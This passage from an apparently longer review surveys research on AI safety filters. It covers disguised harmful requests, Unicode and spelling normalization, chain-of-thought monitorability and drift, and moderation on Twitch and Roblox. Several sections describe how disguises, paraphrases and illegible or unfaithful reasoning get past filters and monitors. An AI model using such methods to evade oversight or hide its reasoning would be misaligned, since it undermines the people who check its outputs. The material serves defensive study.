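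Another reply is to use a filter as powerful as the protected model, which the main theorem does not rule out. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that an equally capable filter could replace the untrusted model, and that someone would then have to make the filter safe too. These are practical objections, and a company might accept them. Judging a request is a narrower job than answering it, so the company might trust a system to judge requests but not to answer them. Ball and colleagues conclude that safe filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its internals. Probes on the protected model's activations have that access and need much less computation.

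The third reply rests on an experiment by Xin and colleagues, who tested six filters separately on 417 harmful requests disguised with ten published attack techniques. They counted a request as missed only if the filter passed both the request and the answer. Nearly every technique was caught by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier work, which tested models without filters, probably overestimated the danger.

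But "at least one filter" is a generous standard. The table shows how the filters did on undisguised requests, including 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

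PromptGuard flagged nearly all the disguised requests, but it also flagged every harmless one, so its detection rate shows nothing about how well it can decipher disguised text. Running several filters together would also combine their false alarms. Llama Guard and o3 would together flag between 14% and 20% of these harmless requests, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. Everyday requests would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers chose harmless requests on sensitive topics. One false alarm was for a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, where the filter had presumably recognized the word "bomb" correctly but misclassified the request.

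o3 gives better support for using a powerful reader. It missed fewer than 10% of the harmful requests for every technique and protected model. On requests that one technique had encoded, it flagged at least 97% before the model answered, while Llama Guard flagged between about a third and just over a half. This is what one would expect if the larger model could read text that the smaller one couldn't. But the researchers did not encode any harmless requests for comparison, and Zhang and colleagues point out that filters in this study may have been reacting to the format.

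Xin and colleagues show that filters stop many known attacks on models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns attacks built for a model that nobody has deployed.

### Reasoning that people cannot follow

The roles are reversed when a monitor examines a model's chain of thought, since the model writes the strange text and the monitor has to recover its meaning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is how well a typical person can follow the reasoning without help, from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language other than the user's could score zero for legibility and still have perfect coverage.

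The strongest models have become harder to monitor, though the reasons differ. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading companies have reported. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible. The problem is therefore sometimes missing text rather than garbled text, and repair cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote.

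An OpenAI report on the misbehaviour of some agents also includes plain-language "translations" of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that the company considered the originals too hard to read. Such a translation is a repair, and it can be wrong. OpenAI printed the originals beside the translations, so readers can check the translations for errors.

Some of this strange language may come from the way developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward a model for a correct final answer, regardless of how it got there. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far the reasoning can move away from ordinary language. Their mild example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. In a more serious case,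 a small Llama model that they had trained on school mathematics confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming the dog. Every word was familiar, but one had changed its meaning.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as follows:

drift = average over prompts of D(human ‖ model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match those of human writers. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows when the model gives very low probabilities to things that people would write. Sullivan and Koller proved that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit it, because the model has to stay close to the examples. In their experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning it could not already do.

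A further theorem seems more worrying for monitoring, because it states that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can expect. But the definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that solved problems people usually get wrong would have drifted even if it wrote in perfectly clear English, because people rarely write correct solutions to those problems. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift, as they define it, can come entirely from the answers, and that they have not shown how much drift real training requires. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a highly capable model has to write illegible reasoning.

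In experiments by Sullivan and Koller, training runs that began with the same model and used the same data developed different habits of language. Sullivan and Koller warn that, after enough drift, even a model trained on the same tasks might be unable to follow another's reasoning. If so, a company could not assume that a closely related model would be a good monitor for its own.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes giving a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measuring how often the weaker model can continue it successfully. This tests legibility better than asking whether the text looks clear, because it checks whether the weaker model can use the text. The weaker model could also succeed by ignoring the text and solving the problem alone, so its score should be compared with its score when it gets no reasoning.

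Even recovering every sentence of the stronger model's reasoning may not reveal how it reached its answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish readable reasoning from faithful reasoning, which matches the computation behind the answer. A model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification. One test they recommend is to reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording contained information that an ordinary reader would have missed.

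*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared how important each reasoning step looks with how much it influenced the answer. The text was a reasonably good guide to the influential steps when the answer was wrong, but hardly any guide when the answer was right. A monitor might therefore be able to find where a failed attempt went wrong, but be poor at identifying which steps mattered in a successful one. Successful attempts are often the important ones for safety, because a model that successfully carries out a harmful plan may have made no mistake in its reasoning.

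## Cleaning text before it is checked

If a filter and a model can read the same text differently, an obvious remedy is to convert the text to a standard form before the filter checks it. Programmers faced a simpler version of this problem long before chatbots. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check an input before converting it to a standard form.

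In the catalogue's example, a program is meant to open only files inside a folder called "safe_dir". Someone enters the path "/safe_dir/../", which passes the program's check because it begins with "/safe_dir/". But two dots mean "go up one folder", so the computer then converts the path to "/", the folder that contains everything else. The fix is to convert the path before checking it.

MITRE also advises against decoding the same input twice. In web addresses, "%20" stands for a space and "%25" for a percent sign. Decoding "%2520" once gives "%20", and decoding it again gives a space. A check that runs between the two decodings will miss the space.

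The operating system defines one standard form for a file path, but "lotbs" has no such form. The model infers internally that it probably means "bolts", and a filter on the request has no access to that inference. An operator can therefore follow MITRE's rule strictly for some kinds of corruption but only approximately for others.

The operator also has to decide which copy the model receives. Cleaning only the filter's copy can lead the filter and the model to read the message differently, as happened with the gnu. If both receive the clean copy, a cleaning mistake affects the model's answer too, and the parent who asked about a toy antelope would get a reply about a gun. The model may still repair damage that the cleaner missed.

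### Standardising characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms of text, two mild and two strong. The mild forms merge different ways of storing the same character, such as "Ç" stored as one character or as "C" followed by a cedilla. The strong forms also remove many formatting differences, so "¼" becomes "1/4" and 2⁵ becomes 25. A question about 2⁵, which equals 32, would become a question about 25. The Consortium warns that the strong forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and on its help page it recommends a mild one for general use.

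None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes text made up only of unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, so normalization can't turn "lotbs" into "bolts". It also doesn't replace a Cyrillic "а" in an English word with the Latin letter.

Replacing look-alikes requires a separate table, which the Unicode Consortium also publishes. According to its *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the table is meant for comparing strings, for example to check whether a new website's name could pass for an existing one, and not for producing text for people to read. Using the table to flag suspicious text would cause many false alarms. The English word "scope", for example, has an exact double in Cyrillic letters, and the Consortium expects a simple test for such doubles to flag many legitimate words in both alphabets.

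Removing invisible characters is safer in most English text, but in Persian one invisible character controls whether neighbouring letters join. The Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names" without it. A cleaner that deleted every invisible character would silently change what a Persian speaker wrote. The Consortium recommends that systems for naming things in such languages accept these characters only where the language needs them, and a text cleaner could do the same.

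Two cleaning methods can also produce different results. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by paultendo, compares the look-alike table with one of the strong normalization forms. Normalization turns "ſ", the long "s" of old books, into "s", but the look-alike table turns it into "f", so "ſun" could become either "sun" or "fun". If an operator cleaned the filter's copy with one method and the model's copy with the other, the two could receive different text, which cleaning should prevent.

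### Correcting spelling

Fixing typos requires a spelling corrector, which has to guess the intended word. Sperduti and Moreo distinguish correcting accidental typos from converting deliberate non-standard forms, such as slang, to standard ones. A program often can't distinguish a typo from a deliberate spelling. A corrector with a standard English dictionary might change the Scots word "bairn" ("child") to "barn", or the surname Freind to "friend".

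Such changes matter more in front of a safety filter than in a word processor, where the writer can see and undo them. A corrector could turn a harmless word into an alarming one, as with the gnu. It could also turn a disguised harmful word into a common harmless one, and the filter would pass a message it might otherwise have caught.

Cleaning can also cause problems with reclaimed words, which are insults that members of the insulted group now use with pride or affection. Some groups spell these words differently to show that they mean them kindly. If a cleaner restores the standard spelling, it removes that signal and passes the slur to the filter. Sperduti and Moreo make a similar point about translating dialect in novels, where the translator may need a character's non-standard speech to find an equivalent in the other language.

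### How much cleaning helps

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tests a text cleaner in front of a small Polish safety classifier of the same name. The classifier decides separately whether a text involves hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. The cleaner needs no training and uses fixed rules to replace Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoin words whose letters are spaced out, shorten runs of repeated characters and turn digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and ordinary numbers alone.

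The researchers measured performance with macro F1, which combines two other measures:

- precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged
- recall = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. This matters here because 97% of the test prompts involved crime. A classifier that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 on micro F1, which pools all the decisions before calculating the score.

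Górski and colleagues altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. On average, the alterations cut the classifier's macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and cleaning the text recovered 0.069 of the 0.091 lost. A typical alteration changed 8.7% of the classifier's category decisions without cleaning (about 226 of 2,600, at five per prompt) and 3.0% with it (about 78).

Cleaning restored all the characters that had been replaced with look-alikes. The researchers chose not to restore missing Polish accents because it is hard to know where they belong, but missing accents had little effect on the classifier anyway. When the researchers combined several alterations, 7.8% of decisions still changed after cleaning.

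The researchers call their test "a partly closed loop" because they wrote both the rules that damaged the text and the rules that cleaned it, and the classifier had already trained on three of the six alterations. The result shows that cleaning works on damage the developers can predict and generate. Someone who studied the cleaner for gaps might get past it more often.

Cleaning can at best restore the classifier's performance on undamaged text, which was modest. At the same settings, Baszta flagged 85.5% of a set of Polish posts that human moderators had allowed, partly because many contained swearing. The cleaning test did not measure whether cleaning would raise that figure, since all 520 prompts were harmful.

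A more ambitious kind of cleaning is to decode a message before classifying it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *DecipherGuard*, a filter that does this, while working with the toll-road company Transurban on a customer-service chatbot. One part of the filter reverses two known encodings and translates other languages into English. Another part is extra training for Llama Guard that adjusts only 0.05% of the model's parameters. The table shows how well each part did on harmful prompts disguised in ten ways.

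| Filter | Disguised prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.7% |
| With decoding | 76.2% |
| With extra training | 91.7% |
| With both | 92.1% |

Decoding helped a lot on its own but added less than half a percentage point after the extra training. This is partly because many of the disguises changed the framing of a request rather than its characters, so there was nothing to decode. The trained filter may also have learned to recognise the disguises. That would be a good result if only people with bad intentions used them, but the filter would also block harmless messages in the same form. Testing it on harmless messages with the same disguises would show whether this happens.

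### Cleaning in use and cleaning in training

Cleaning the text a filter checks does not mean developers should also clean its training text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a detector of AI-written text on cleaned text and another on uncleaned text, then tested each on both. The table shows how much AI-written text each combination caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human writing.

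| | Text cleaned before checking | Text left as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on cleaned text | 94.5% | 79.5% |
| Trained on uncleaned text | 96.6% | 93.8% |

Much of the training data came from a collection that contains each article in its original form and in twelve altered versions. Cleaning turned some of the altered versions back into exact copies of the original, and the researchers' software then deleted them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 remained. This left much less damaged text for training the detector.

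Almost all the benefit of cleaning was for two of the twelve alterations, look-alike characters and invisible spaces. Without cleaning at any stage, the detector caught 85.8% of AI-written texts with look-alike characters and 73.8% of those with invisible spaces. Cleaning before checking raised both figures to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

The 79.5% in the table is clearly worse than the other three figures, but the differences among those three could be due to chance. Mady and colleagues trained each version only once for the table, and when they trained one version three times from different random starting points, its scores varied by almost 11 points. The detector looks for AI authorship rather than harm. The result probably applies to safety filters too, since they also learn from examples, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

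Cleaning made practically no difference on two collections of English text that had none of these alterations, so it appears to affect ordinary English writers very little. It could cause more problems in other languages. The cleaner removes accents, which would turn the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"). A child's question about someone's age could then trigger a filter for sexual content.

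### Filters that can read damaged text

Text needs less cleaning if the filter can cope with errors. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on 900 Polish texts and on a noisy copy of them, in which each text had between 1 and 20 random errors, including wrong keys, missing accents, scanning errors and swapped letters. The scores are F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe texts.

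| Filter | Original texts | Noisy texts |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with two more sets of training data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, a Polish language model with about 124 million parameters, lost only 1.4 points on the noisy texts, while GPT-4.1, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, lost 25. A bigger filter is therefore not necessarily more robust, even though bigger models usually recover more damaged text. GPT-4.1 may have read the noisy texts well enough but judged them differently, though the scores don't separate reading errors from changes in judgement.

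More training data made HerBERT slightly better on clean text and noticeably worse on noisy text. A developer who compared the two versions only on clean text would pick the one that handles noisy text worse.

Training on deliberately damaged text is a more direct approach. Górski and colleagues did this with three language models while choosing one for Baszta, and tested them on undamaged prompts. Macro F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.611 for one model and from 0.158 to 0.211 for another, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for the third, so training on damaged text did not consistently lower scores on clean text. Developers would still need to damage harmless examples as well as harmful ones, for the same reason that Karne had to add harmless requests in indirect wording.

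### Asking a model what the text means

A capable language model could rewrite each message in plain, correctly spelled language for the filter. This would handle typos that no fixed table covers, but it adds a third system that can misread the text. When Qwen copied the robe problem, it changed the robe to a robot, which would have misled any filter that relied on the copy.

Even an accurate rewording can change a filter's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase chatbot answers, then ran the different versions through six guard models. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

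Half of the answers that the larger Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, but only 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. If the same holds for rewritten requests, a rewriting step would be more likely to make harmful requests look safe than to make safe ones look harmful. Another reason to expect this is that guards often miss indirectly worded harmful requests, as Karne found, and a polite model might well soften blunt language as it rewrites.

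These figures probably overstate the danger for a filter that receives only one rewritten version, since an answer with many paraphrases has many chances to flip. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning, so some flips may reflect real changes in meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training guards to score all paraphrases of an answer similarly. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose by two points. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In these styles, Llama Guard changed its verdict less often on unsafe answers (37% instead of 58%) but more often on safe ones (10.0% instead of 6.5%).

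### Using the model's own interpretation

MITRE recommends converting an input to the application's own internal representation before checking it. For a language model, the closest equivalent is its activations. A probe on the activations doesn't need a spelling dictionary or a separate rewriting model, because it uses whatever meaning the protected model has recovered from the text.

David and colleagues found that its accuracy depends on its position, and Karne found that it inherits the model's errors about what is harmful. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from another usually lacks. That company would have to clean the text, use a stronger outside filter or check the model's answer.

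### Keeping the original

Cleaning a message removes evidence of how it was written. A moderator who reviews a blocked message may need to know whether the writer made one typo or disguised every important word. Someone who appeals against a block also needs the words they typed. The operator should therefore store the original message even if the filter checks only a clean copy.

The filter needs to check only the cleaned text when cleaning is almost certain to preserve the meaning, as when it converts between two ways of storing "Ç". When cleaning involves a guess, the filter should check both the original and the cleaned text. A simple policy is to block the message if either version looks unsafe. This catches more harmful messages, but the false alarms from both checks add up, as they do when several filters run together.

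It would be better to treat a disagreement between the two verdicts as a reason to look more closely:

| Original | Clean copy | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Let the model answer |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Block the message |
| Safe | Unsafe | Send both copies and the conversation to a stronger filter, since this could be a disguise or another gnu |
| Unsafe | Safe | Do the same, since the cleaner may have removed the harmful word |

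Only a small share of messages should need this extra check, so the operator can afford a slower and more capable model for it.

### Is bad spelling suspicious?

Flagging all corrupted text as suspicious, instead of cleaning it first, can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 50,000 contain innocent errors and 100 are disguised harmful requests. A filter that flags every corrupted message catches all 100 harmful requests but also flags the 50,000 innocent messages, so only about one alarm in 500 is correct.

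A second check improves the odds considerably. The table compares two error rates on the innocent messages, assuming that the second check recognises 90 of the 100 disguised requests.

| Policy | Innocent messages flagged | Disguised requests flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all corrupted text | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Add a check that is wrong about 1% of innocent messages | 500 | 90 | 15% |
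| Add a check that is wrong about 0.1% of them | 50 | 90 | 64% |

Even a check that is right about 99% of innocent messages produces mostly false alarms, because innocent messages are so much more common than harmful ones. Górski and colleagues cite figures from the developers of a rival Polish filter, who compared it with several others on real user messages, of which only a few per cent were harmful. The share of alarms that were correct was 77.7% for the developers' own filter, but 31.6% and 11.4% for two of the others. The filter that scored 11.4% did well on a public test in which 43.7% of the texts were harmful. Results on a test with so many harmful texts therefore give little idea of what share of a filter's alarms will be correct in ordinary use.

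Corruption is some evidence that a message is a disguised request. In the invented example, the chance is one in 10,000 for a random message and about one in 500 for a corrupted one, which is 20 times as high. That is still far too low to justify blocking the message, but it might justify sending it to a better filter. Xin and colleagues found that o3 cost about one cent and took seven seconds per conversation. Checking all 50,100 corrupted messages would therefore cost about $500, and the delay would fall almost entirely on people who make spelling mistakes.

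How suspicious corrupted text is depends heavily on the kind of corruption. Suppose that in every million messages, only 20 innocent English messages and 10 disguised requests have an invisible character after every letter. One in three alarms for this pattern would then be correct. An operator could reasonably treat such text with more suspicion than a message full of swapped letters, if the rule allowed for languages such as Persian, which use invisible characters in ordinary writing.

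### Ordinary writers

A filter that flags messages for containing errors treats people unequally. Someone who makes errors in 40% of their messages will be flagged eight times as often as someone who makes them in 5%, even if their requests are no worse. Dyslexic people, children and people writing in a second language are likely to be flagged more often.

Direct evidence about these groups is scarce. Mady and colleagues warn that detectors of AI-written text may produce false positives for non-native speakers and writers of minority dialects, but they don't measure this. Krasnodębska and colleagues and Górski and colleagues both used programs to create their errors, and neither group reports results for dyslexic writers, children or language learners. Random errors are a poor substitute for real ones. Someone who spells by sound might write "fone" for "phone" throughout a message, while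 a language learner might choose a real but wrong word that a spelling corrector would miss.

PL-Guard's F1 scores are also limited because they combine harmful texts that the filter missed with harmless texts that it flagged. Llama Guard's score fell from 0.840 to 0.753 on noisy text, but the filter could have missed more harmful texts, flagged more harmless ones, or both. The score therefore doesn't show how often the filter wrongly blocks harmless messages, which is what a writer with poor spelling mainly needs to know.

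A better test would collect harmless messages from dyslexic writers, children and language learners, with their consent, and have copies corrected by people who know what each writer meant. Comparing the false positive rates on the two versions would separate the effect of spelling from that of topic. Repeating the comparison with a cleaner in place would show whether it helps these writers or creates new mistakes. The Arizona State study found that typos can push a model's safety behaviour in either direction, so the answer isn't obvious.

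### Moderation on Twitch and Roblox

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) examined automatic moderation on a real platform, although it did not test text cleaning. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through AutoMod, the moderation tool of the video-streaming site Twitch, using private channels that no other users could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

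AutoMod was also much too strict about some harmless messages. The researchers asked a language model to write educational or supportive sentences containing sensitive words, a use that Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The sentences came from only 20 sensitive phrases, so the exact figures may not apply to everyday chat, but both are far above the 22%.

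Better spelling correction would not fix most of AutoMod's misses. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, and it found none in 89.8% of them. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed comments, AutoMod blocked every one. It apparently relies on a set of offensive words and makes little use of the sentence's meaning. Cleaning the text would help such a filter find more of those words, including in supportive sentences that it should not block.

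For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about two million chat messages from public servers for four popular games on Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. Roblox had replaced part of the text with "#" symbols in 88,273 messages, or about 4%. Plenty of unsafe content remained visible, and readers could often tell what partly masked messages meant. The researchers found that the system was particularly poor at recognising harm that developed over several messages, each of which might look innocent alone.

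Some users tried other spellings after Roblox masked their messages. A new spelling right after a block is probably a better sign of deliberate disguise than bad spelling alone. But a child whose harmless message is replaced with "#" symbols may also try another spelling. The recordings can't show how often this happens, because they contain only the text as it appeared after masking.
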